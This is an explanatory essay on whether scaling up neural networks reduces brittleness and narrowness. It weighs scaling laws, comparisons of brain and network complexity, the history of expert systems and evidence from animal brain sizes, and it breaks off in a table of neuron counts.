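# Does increasing model size make machine intelligence less brittle and less narrow?

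## The question, its terms and the argument from complexity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can beat human experts at a task and then fail at a version of it that people would find no harder. For example, programs can learn to play the video game *Breakout*, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, better than people do, using only the pixels on the screen and the score. But their play can become catastrophically poor if the rules change slightly or a few pixels are different, as *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* recounts, while human players cope with such changes.

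Size may explain the difference. A human brain has far more connections than any of those programs and does a much wider range of things, so perhaps the programs are brittle and narrow because they are simple. If so, larger models should lose both faults. The *Breakout* programs date from the 2010s and were small. Developers have since built models many thousands of times larger, so researchers can test this prediction.

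### Networks and how they learn

Most present AI systems are artificial neural networks, which calculate in layers. The input is a set of numbers that represent pieces of text or the brightness of pixels. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the network's parameters, nearly all of which are weights. Model size is the number of parameters.

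*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes how a neural network is trained. Its parameters start out random. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss function scores how wrong the prediction was, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce that score, the loss. After many rounds, engineers measure the loss on examples held out of training to find out whether the network has learned something general or only memorised the training examples.

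Pretraining is the long first stage of training, usually on a very large amount of text or images. A language model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the word that follows "the cat jumped on the". The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. Developers then adapt the model to particular tasks with a little more training. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* points out that this indirect method now works better than building a system for the narrow task from the start, in both language and vision.

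Later training often works by reinforcement. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reinforcement to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computation when they run. Neither technique adds parameters, but both can matter a good deal. DeLong (2025), in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs*, quotes the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka on the muted reception of two new flagship models that spring, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4. Raschka took this reception as a sign that size and data alone were nearing their limits. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, trained with ten times the compute of its predecessor o1, suggested to him that reinforcement could still bring substantial improvements.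 When a newer model is less brittle than an older one, its size is therefore only one possible reason.

What size does buy, on average, follows a regular pattern. When data are plentiful, the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters:

$$L(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

Here *N* is model size, *L* is the loss on held-out data, and α is a positive number estimated by fitting a curve to results from networks of different sizes. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give values from 0.07 to 0.35 across vision, language and audio, but these relate loss to training compute, which grows with both size and data. If α for size alone were 0.07, a network ten times larger would have 10^−0.07, or about 0.85, times the loss, a cut of 15 per cent. The next tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by another 15 per cent, and halving the original loss would take a network about 20,000 times larger. If α were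 0.35, a network seven times larger would be enough, so whether growth is a practical remedy depends on the exponent.

The loss in this formula is an average over examples from the same source as the training data. That average could keep falling while networks still fail on kinds of input that are rare in that source. The scaling law is therefore good evidence that bigger networks predict better, but it is not, on its own, evidence about brittleness.

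### Brittleness and narrowness

A system is brittle if its performance drops when an input or situation changes in a way that should matter little or not at all. It is narrow if it is competent at only a small range of tasks, however well it performs them.

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, described the programs of the day as standing on a high plateau of competence and dropping off sharply at its edge. People drop off too, but their plateau is much broader and their fall gentler. In this picture, narrowness depends on the plateau's width and brittleness on the steepness of its edge.

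The image of the plateau is incomplete, because networks can also fail far from its edge. Adding a carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda can make a network classify the animal as a gibbon, even though the network has learned to recognise pandas. The textbook Deep Learning with Python gives this as evidence of brittleness.

Inaccuracy is also different from brittleness. A model that correctly names 60 of 100 photographs, and still names 60 after somebody dims them, is inaccurate but not brittle to dimming. A model that falls from 99 to 40 is brittle, because it keeps only about 40 per cent of its original accuracy. The share a model keeps is its relative robustness. Comparisons between small and large models often depend on this distinction, since a large model can do better on dim photographs simply because it does better on all photographs.

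Deciding which changes "should not matter" takes judgement. Most cases are easy, such as rewording a question, which should not change the answer, or changing a digit in a sum, which should. But the judges are people, and they will tend to pick changes that people find trivial. That probably tilts the comparison slightly in favour of humans.

A system can have either fault, brittleness or narrowness, without the other. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that in 1992 Sphinx II, a speech transcriber from Carnegie Mellon University, could handle arbitrary speakers of English and a vocabulary of several thousand words. It was narrow because it could only transcribe, but it still worked with new speakers. A language model that can discuss law, cookery and chemistry, yet changes its answer when somebody rephrases the question, is broad and brittle. The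 factory robots of the 1990s had both faults. They followed prearranged routes, and *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) reports that a shifted bar code or a blocked corridor easily confused them. The engineer in Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper has neither fault. When faced with an unfamiliar faulty circuit, the engineer falls back on general electronics, then on experience of the same company's other products, and finally on switching the device off and on again.

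### The argument in three premises

The case for size can be set out like this.

1. Brains have much greater functional complexity than present AI systems.
2. Low functional complexity causes brittleness and narrowness.
3. Increasing model size raises functional complexity.

Therefore, increasing model size will reduce brittleness and narrowness.

Functional complexity is the number of different input-dependent operations a system can carry out. A brick wall has many parts but no functional complexity, because it carries out no such operations. How to measure functional complexity is a separate problem.

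The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. The comparison with brains serves as evidence. Brains are the one familiar example of a very complex system that seems largely free of brittleness and narrowness, and without that example there would be much less reason to think that complexity removes these faults.

Refuting premise 1 would require a fair measure of functional complexity on which a present network equalled a brain. Counting parts will neither prove nor refute the premise. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, compares the roughly 0.1 trillion parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a very rough figure of 100 trillion for the human brain, and adds that many findings in neuroscience would make each of the brain's "parameters" worth thousands of artificial ones. Yet Gwern finds it hard to believe that GPT-3 does less than a hundred-thousandth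 of what a brain does. Either brains waste much of their capacity or the count is a poor guide to function. *The cost of unmodeled biological complexity in artificial neural networks* lays out a pragmatist position, on which the only structures that matter in a network are those that make it work for its purpose. On that view, much of the brain's intricacy might be irrelevant to the comparison.

Premise 2 is a causal claim, so a correlation is not enough to support it. Brains differ from networks in their bodies, evolutionary past and way of learning, as well as in complexity. Simple systems that cope well with surprises would count against the premise, as would complex ones that stay brittle. The clearest refutation would be an experiment that removed the faults by changing something else, such as the training data, while holding functional complexity fixed.

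Premise 3 would be false if larger networks carried out the same operations as smaller ones, with the extra parameters being redundant. There is some reason to suspect this. Gwern notes that engineers can shrink a network like GPT-3 by orders of magnitude, and that small networks can match large ones after long and wasteful enough training. If most of the parameters can be removed, it is not obvious what they added. They may have made a good solution easier to find during training, but that is a different benefit from the one in the premise.

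Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if low complexity is what currently keeps the faults in place. If the faults also have another cause, they could persist after complexity increases. The premises also don't establish how quickly the faults would shrink. If brittleness shrank only as fast as the loss does at an exponent of 0.07, halving it would take that same 20,000-fold increase. The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as developers giving their larger models more data. Measuring the faults in models of different sizes tests the conclusion directly, but finding out whether the argument explains the result takes more work.

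### Where the idea came from

Researchers were complaining about the brittleness of expert systems, programs built from if-then rules that engineers drew out of human specialists, decades before anyone could try to fix brittleness by enlarging a network. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many useful tasks, because the tasks were so narrow. Outside those tasks, the programs could give absurd answers. For example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude from the reddish spots on the body of a ten-year-old car that the car had measles. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes a 1983 passage in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already defined brittle programs as ones that are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limitations.

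Douglas Lenat thought the missing ingredient was knowledge. When people's expertise runs out, they draw on more general facts or on analogies from remote fields. A doctor with no idea what to do next, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy to contain. The CYC project therefore set out to write down, over a decade, the common sense that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have. It was a scaling programme of a sort, intended to scale the stock of facts and rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum even proposed that intelligence needed no sophisticated new control structure.

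John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, looked to learning instead, in a 1986 chapter titled *Escaping Brittleness*. *Adaptive Computation* describes his classifier systems, in which if-then rules compete to act. Rules whose predictions lead to reward grow stronger, and a procedure modelled on natural selection recombines good rules into new ones. General rules cover common cases, and more specific rules handle the exceptions. New rules do not disturb well-practised behaviour but are available in unfamiliar situations, which Holland called "a graceful way of handling perpetual novelty". Neither Holland nor Lenat attributed brittleness to the machines being too small.

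In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared animals by their number of neurons: about a thousand for a slug, a million for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, a billion for vision with images, and a hundred billion for anything near human intelligence. He also estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second, each to a whole million-point image. The PDP-10, a standard laboratory computer of the time, would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, making it 1.6 million times slower. Moravec reduced this figure by roughly a factor of ten because not every operation has to cover the whole image, but the gap was still enormous, and he blamed it for the field's disappointing progress.

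By 1998 Moravec was matching machines to animals by computing power. Computer programs could imitate the retina's edge and motion detection at about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for a whole human brain. On this scale, a self-driving vehicle with 100 MIPS matched a housefly. The essay of 2000 explicitly linked computing power to brittleness. The factory robots that lost their way when a bar code was shifted had insect-level computing power, and Moravec compared them to ants stuck on a circular scent trail and moths trapped by streetlights.

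Moravec was counting operations per second rather than model size, but he thought the two go together. He allowed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons), which came to 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, about the same ratio as in ordinary computers.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas then current would be sure to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection to Moravec's 1998 essay. He argued that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems they believed were limited by a lack of knowledge,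 and that if they were right, there was no particular reason for progress on those problems to follow computing power. Moravec partly conceded the point, writing that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second.

Networks that learn from huge datasets were a way to supply both. But *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) still found brittleness "rampant", in trained systems just as in the expert systems of the 1980s. Even so, after 2020, with regular scaling laws established for language models, much of the industry adopted the scaling hypothesis as its working assumption. The hypothesis is that a general learning method will produce more ability as parameters, data and compute are added. A critic writing in Fortune (2025) recalls that Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, declared in May 2022, "It's all about scale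 now!" The hypothesis is broader than the argument from complexity, since it covers data and compute as well as size, and people can hold it without any view about brains.

The main rival view is that brains and networks differ in how they learn. The NeuroAI paper attributes the *Breakout* failures to a mapping from pixels to actions that need not involve any understanding of the objects in the game. If that is right, a larger network with the same training might only learn a more elaborate mapping. Gwern offers a more specific theory, though he rates his confidence in it as "unlikely". He suggests that brains are far larger than their tasks require and learn in large, rough steps from small but varied experience. A system that learns this way performs badly for a long time and memorises little, but eventually generalises well. Language models learn from far more data and retain much more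 of it. In this theory, size helps only in combination with a different way of learning. Gwern proposes testing it by training networks of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with unusually large adjustments at each, and then trying them on arithmetic and on deliberately altered images.

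## Functional complexity, and how brains and artificial networks compare

The argument's first premise is that brains have much greater functional complexity than present AI systems. Most people would probably accept this immediately because a brain has so many more parts, but it isn't obvious how well the number of parts in a system predicts the number of things it does.

### Four measures of complexity

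People who call a system complex may have any of these in mind:

- the number of parts, such as synapses in a brain or parameters in a network;
- the number of operations per second, or how much calculating the system does;
- the length of the shortest description, meaning the number of bits in the shortest computer program that would reproduce the system's behaviour;
- the number of distinct functions the system performs, where a function is a way of turning inputs into outputs, such as adding two numbers or recognising a face.

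Functional complexity is the number of functions. People often use the number of parts or operations as a substitute because it is much easier to estimate, but a small example shows how misleading this can be.

Suppose two programs multiply pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. One looks up the answer in a table of every product. The table has a million entries, and each takes 20 bits because the largest product is 998,001, so the table takes up 2.5 megabytes. The other program uses long multiplication and fits into a few hundred bytes. Both answer all million questions correctly, so they perform the same single function, though one is thousands of times larger than the other.

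If the programmer writes another few hundred bytes of code for addition, subtraction and division, the small program performs four functions and the large one still performs one, so ranking them by size puts them in the wrong order. Counting operations doesn't help either, because the table needs one step per answer, while long multiplication needs nine single-digit products and some additions.

The length of the shortest description is a better measure of complexity here. Running the short program on every pair of numbers generates the table, so the table's shortest description is at most slightly longer than the program. But refilling the table with random numbers would make it useless and yet far more complex by this measure. No short program could reproduce it, and its shortest description would grow to about 20 million bits.

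The two programs also differ in brittleness. The table has no answer for 1,000 times 7, whereas long multiplication works on numbers of any length. Extending the table to four-digit numbers would take 100 million entries, and it would still fail completely from 10,000 upwards.

Functions are hard to count because the total depends on how finely one divides them. Recognising faces could be one function, or one for each face. Some comparisons don't depend on this choice. For example, a calculator that adds and multiplies has greater functional complexity than one that only multiplies, however finely one divides the functions. Brains and language models are harder to compare. In *Hostages*, an essay on the future of his profession, Ernesto Mordecki (2026) describes models that answer mathematicians' questions, write and run their programs and prove their theorems. Few people can do all of that,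 but any healthy person can walk across a room, smell smoke and remember a single event for years. Neither list contains the other, so whether premise 1 holds depends on how much weight each ability gets.

Researchers use the term expressivity for what a network could do, as distinct from what it currently does. *Dendrites and Efficiency* defines it as a network's ability to represent multiple functions. A huge network with random parameters has great expressivity because it could be trained to do many different things, but until then it does nothing useful.

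### Counting the parts

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, according to Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Mordecki estimates that the largest current artificial networks have roughly 10^11 to 10^12 parameters. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a count disclosed by developers. If both ranges are right, the brain has between 100 and 10,000 synapses for every parameter in the largest networks.

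A synapse may store less than a parameter does, however. Carlsmith cites one estimate of at least 4.7 bits per synapse and others as low as a quarter of a bit, while engineers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits. At 4.7 bits each, the brain's synapses would hold between about 60 and 600 terabytes. A network with 10^12 parameters takes up 2 terabytes. The brain would then store 30 to 300 times as much as the network, although it has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as the network has parameters. These totals are also a rough upper limit on the length of the shortest description of what each has stored, since a full list of the stored values is itself a description. It is unknown how much shorter the shortest description would be in either case.

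Even when every part of a system is known, it can be unclear what the parts do. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reports that nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts. He also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, they failed to arrive at a meaningful account of how it processes information.

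### Why a synapse is not simply a parameter

In the simplest picture, a synapse and a parameter do the same job. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, and each synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the combined changes push the voltage past a threshold, that neuron fires too. An artificial unit similarly adds up its inputs, each weighted by a parameter. But a real neuron receives most of its inputs along branches called dendrites, which do some processing of their own.

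In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how complex a neuron is by testing how large an artificial network it takes to imitate one, since a more complex neuron should need a larger network. They started from a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, a type of neuron with elaborate dendrites. They fed random patterns of spikes into the model's synapses, recorded its output millisecond by millisecond, and trained networks of various sizes to predict that output from the same input.

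They first tried the method on a textbook neuron that only adds up its inputs, leaks voltage over time and fires at a threshold. A single artificial unit was enough, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 1 means always rating a moment when the neuron fires above a moment when it doesn't, and 0.5 is chance. The pyramidal cell was much harder. A thorough search of fully connected networks, both deep and wide, found none that fitted well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every point in time, scored 0.991 with seven layers of 128 units. The 2021 journal version gives a range of five to eight layers and adds that the network still did well on inputs far outside those it had trained on. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a news page from the researchers' own institute, puts the result at 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one biological neuron.

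Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor, NMDA. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, so the effect of a spike at one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses over the last few tens of milliseconds. An NMDA synapse therefore can't be described by a single artificial weight, which multiplies its input by the same number every time.

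Processing of this sort lets a single neuron do things that a single artificial unit can't. An example is exclusive or (XOR), the task of responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. Take a unit that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. To fire for either input alone, it needs

$$w_1 > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad w_2 > \theta$$

No choice of weights lets a single threshold unit solve XOR, which requires it to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight must be more than the threshold θ for the unit to fire on either input alone, and θ must be zero or more for it not to fire when both inputs are off. The two weights then add up to more than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which certain calcium channels enabled dendrites to solve this problem. The pulses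 from these channels are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and weaken as the input grows, so two inputs together can produce a smaller response than one.

It is much less clear how many parameters correspond to one synapse. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* puts the seven-layer network at 9.2 million parameters. The paper's own four-layer version, trained for a neuron with 2,200 synapses, has 31 million, or about 14,000 per synapse, mainly because it divides time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. But *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) matched a detailed model of the same type of cell with only a few thousand parameters, using components modelled on biology, such as internal memories that fade at different rates. Carlsmith gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for an average neuron, so this result would imply roughly one parameter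 per synapse.

The millions of parameters must therefore partly reflect a poor match between the imitating network and the neuron. Drawing a smooth circle with straight lines takes many of them, even though a circle is a simple shape. The size of a network that imitates the neuron successfully only sets an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, and a better network design can lower that limit.

The method is more reliable for comparing neurons with one another, because the same network design can imitate each of them. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a fixed width were worse at imitating a human pyramidal cell than a rat one, at every depth tried. However, all these networks imitated computer models of neurons rather than real neurons. A living brain might also use only part of what its neurons can do, a question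 ELSC leaves to future work.

The most important question for scaling is whether larger numbers of simple neurons can replace complicated ones, and researchers now have a way to study it. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of Expressive Leaky Memory neurons, in which experimenters can either give each neuron more internal memory while keeping the number of neurons fixed, or add neurons without changing the individual ones. Anyone who hopes that model size will make up for simple units is assuming that adding neurons can substitute for giving each neuron more memory.

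### How much the brain calculates

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s, would be enough to perform any task the brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

The one he trusts most, the mechanistic method, adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signals. Its core is one multiplication:

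$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}\text{ synapses}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\text{ spikes per second}) \times (1\text{ to }100\text{ FLOPs per spike}) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\text{ FLOP/s}$$

Many earlier estimates assumed far higher firing rates, but by one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would already use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The figure of one operation per spike assumes that a spike only adds the synapse's strength to the next neuron's voltage, while the figure of 100 leaves room for complications. Determining whether a neuron fires takes another 5,000 to a million FLOP/s per neuron in standard neuron models. For 100 billion neurons, this comes to between about 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which doesn't push the total out of the range.

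In the functional method, a researcher picks a part of the brain whose work engineers can already reproduce, finds how much computation that takes, and scales that figure up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain and partly because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does.

The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to put an upper bound on its computation. Under Landauer's principle, each irreversible step in a computation, such as erasing a bit, requires a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can perform at most roughly 10^22 such steps per second. The communication method estimates the brain's computation from the amount of traffic between neurons. A calculation by the research group AI Impacts, which Carlsmith reports but did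 not vet, gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He stresses that these are back-of-the-envelope calculations and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. He is estimating how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed, and compares himself to somebody who studies an existing brick bridge to work out how many bricks would be enough to build another. The old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer builder might need far fewer.

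Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's 10^15. The choice of neuron model alone can produce a gap of that order. Suppose a model imitating a neuron uses each parameter once per millisecond, at two operations each. With the convolutional network's 9.2 million parameters, one neuron would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and 86 billion neurons would need about 10^21. With 5,000 parameters, in line with the leaner design, the total would be below 10^18. Both totals are probably too high, because roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few synapses.

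A current language model does about two operations per parameter for each word, or piece of a word, that it produces. A model with 10^12 parameters, all in use, would run at 10^14 FLOP/s if it produced 50 words a second. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure and a millionth or less of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. So on this measure, premise 1 could be barely true or true by a very large margin.

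### Small systems that do a lot

If brains do vastly more than artificial networks, it is odd that such smaller networks can do as much as they do. Gwern therefore doubts that GPT-3 does as little as a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does. If it did, the brain would have some 99,999 other abilities, each needing a whole GPT-3, and it is hard to say what they could be. The models of 2026 can do far more than GPT-3 with, on Mordecki's figures, at most about ten times as many parameters, so it is now even harder to explain how they do so much if brains do vastly more.

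The other possibility is that brains have spare capacity, and Gwern gives some evidence for it. Children can lose an entire hemisphere to surgery early in life and still develop surprisingly well. Researchers have struggled to find brain damage that lowers general intelligence rather than a specific ability. A dragonfly homes in on its prey with signals from just 16 neurons. Gwern also notes that speculative extrapolations of the scaling laws for artificial networks to human-level performance generally don't reach the quadrillions of parameters we would expect if each biological part were worth thousands of artificial ones.

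Spare capacity might still explain why brains aren't brittle, since a brain that keeps working after losing half its tissue is degrading gracefully. But the robustness would then come from redundancy (having more parts than the functions require), whereas the argument from complexity is that it comes from the functions themselves.

Part of the puzzle comes from comparing a language model with a whole brain, most of which has little to do with language. The two areas that neuroscientists most closely associate with language, Broca's and Wernicke's, cover about 3 of the 50 or so regions on the standard map of the cortex, or 6 per cent. If they have 6 per cent of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons, and each neuron has 1,000 synapses, they have about a trillion synapses, roughly as many as the largest language models have parameters. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten,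 since some neurons have 10,000 synapses. Language also uses other parts of the brain, and the language areas do other things, such as helping to control the movements of speech. Still, the estimate suggests that much of the difference in size may be because the brain does more jobs than a language model.

In a write-up of an internship at Open Philanthropy, guicost compared bees with an artificial classifier on one task, few-shot image classification, which means sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. The bee data came from a 2004 experiment. Each bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture and then chose between four others, one of which led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. For three days the correct choice was always the picture identical to the sample, and each bee made about 80 rewarded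 visits. In the main test, the correct choice was a different picture from the same category. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, although they had not been trained on categories. They probably saw each picture at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

The classifier, published in 2019, chose correctly among five categories 72.8 per cent of the time. guicost estimates that the bees would have scored 55 per cent on that task. To estimate the bee's computation, guicost applied Carlsmith's mechanistic method to a million neurons and a billion synapses, assumed that a third of the brain was at work, and guessed that a choice takes five seconds. This gives about 2 × 10^10 operations per picture. The classifier needed about 2 × 10^7, a thousandth as many, but the bees needed orders of magnitude fewer practice tasks. Evolution may have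 given the bees relevant knowledge from birth, which would make their learning look more efficient than it is. Similarly, the classifier's operation count leaves out the large amount of computation used to train it.

In a reply to the study, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the classifier only classifies, whereas a bee uses the same small brain to fly, judge distances, notice movement and do many other things. He added that a bee may recognise the right picture but go somewhere else. Shah guessed that a machine able to do broad, economically important work would have an advantage over the human brain closer to 20-fold than 1,000-fold.

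The bee result is ambiguous evidence for premise 1. A brain that uses a thousand times as much computation on a task as a machine does may be supporting many other abilities with the same tissue, in which case its functional complexity is high, or it may simply be inefficient. Deciding between these explanations would require listing what else a bee can do and working out how much computation a machine would need for each ability.

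### Does the brain's complexity show that complexity is necessary?

Even if the brain does have much greater functional complexity, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* gives reason to doubt that a machine needs the same complexity to be as capable. It argues against people who point to some feature of the brain that AI lacks and conclude that transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the world, must be a long way off.

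He asks the reader to imagine that transformative AI required only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, with ten times as much training. He thinks human brains would look no different in that case. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even more dangerous, so evolution would still favour tricks that save space. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances, so evolution would still favour instincts that reduce the need for learning. Evolution also tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it can easily find intricate designs. And much of the brain's intricacy may make animals want the things that lead to offspring without making them more capable. Since brains would be complicated whether or not a simpler design could work, their complexity is almost no evidence that machines need it.

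Kokotajlo's main example is aircraft. In the 1890s a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that engineers couldn't reproduce or explain, such as how they soar for long distances without flapping. He suspected that the real obstacle had been engine power relative to weight. He had an assistant collect data on historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Aeroplanes never needed to flap or to be as energy-efficient as birds.

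Kokotajlo thinks that the corresponding variables for AI are size and training time. He claims that more power, or more size, makes a working design easier to find, but not that enlarging a failed design will make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times more powerful. If Kokotajlo is right, a brittle network might stay brittle when it is enlarged, even though a robust design is easier to find among larger networks.

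One reply is that flight may be an unusually favourable example. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, which suggests that it isn't very hard, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once. Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging precedent. We know from the stars that it works, and physicists have long known that temperature and pressure are among the key variables, but decades of effort have not produced a commercial power station. Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent of flight weak evidence and would like to see a survey of other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

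He also says that a sound argument from the brain would have to show that the feature in question is necessary, and that engineers won't obtain it fairly soon after they have enough size and training time. He thinks there is a decent argument of this kind about learning from little data, which he sketches without endorsing. The argument is that an AI that managed companies or designed chips couldn't learn by making millions of expensive mistakes, and that although larger networks learn from fewer examples, they might still fall well short of people even after growing by several more orders of magnitude.

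Another reply applies specifically to functional complexity. Kokotajlo's reasons explain why evolution would build a brain in a complicated way, but functional complexity is about how many things the brain does. An aeroplane lacks most of a bird's abilities because its designers wanted only flight. It can't land on a branch or find its own food, so it is an extremely narrow substitute for a bird. For narrowness, then, premise 2 is close to true by definition, since no system can be competent at a wide range of tasks while performing only a few functions. The same isn't true of brittleness, because a very simple system can still be robust. Long multiplication, for example, performs a single function and never fails on an unfamiliar number.

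## Whether animals with larger brains are more flexible

Animal brains evolved rather than being engineered, so they offer a separate test of premise 2, that low functional complexity causes brittleness and narrowness. They also vary widely in size. Among mammals alone, the largest are about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. If premise 2 is true, animals with simple brains should cope badly when circumstances change and manage only a small range of tasks. But biologists can't count a brain's functions any better than engineers can count a network's, so they measure size instead. Evidence that animals with larger brains are more flexible would therefore support premises 2 and 3 together, but neither separately.

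### Which kind of size?

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) cites a meta-analysis in which absolute brain size was the best predictor of cognitive ability among non-human primates. It predicts ability much less well across orders of mammals. The capuchin monkey, with a 52-gram brain, is far more versatile than the capybara, a giant rodent with a 75-gram brain. Ranking animals by brain size would also put humans below elephants and several whales.

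Many biologists preferred size relative to the body. They reasoned that a large body takes a lot of brain just to run it, so only the surplus is available for anything clever. The encephalization quotient (EQ) measures that surplus:

$$\text{EQ} = \frac{\text{actual brain mass}}{\text{brain mass expected for the animal's body mass}}$$

An animal's encephalization quotient (EQ) is its brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. The expected brain mass rises roughly as the three-quarter power of body mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another should have a brain 8 times as heavy. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives humans an EQ of 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5. That order looks sensible, but capuchins have much higher EQs than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

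Herculano-Houzel's laboratory counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, then counting the nuclei. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent with a brain as heavy as ours would have about 12 billion neurons, compared with our 86 billion.

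The human brain's 86 billion neurons are also about what the primate rule relating brain size to neuron count predicts. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that our abilities may come simply from having so many neurons. This is the closest idea in biology to the scaling hypothesis. But a neuron count doesn't show how neurons connect or learn, so it can't establish that evolution only added neurons.

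Elephants complicate the use of total neuron count to explain flexibility. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The researchers suspect that the extra neurons there help control the trunk and process very low-pitched calls. The cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel gives the corresponding figures for apes in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain*.

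| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 0.5 kg | 33 billion (predicted) | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 0.4 kg | 28 billion (predicted) | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

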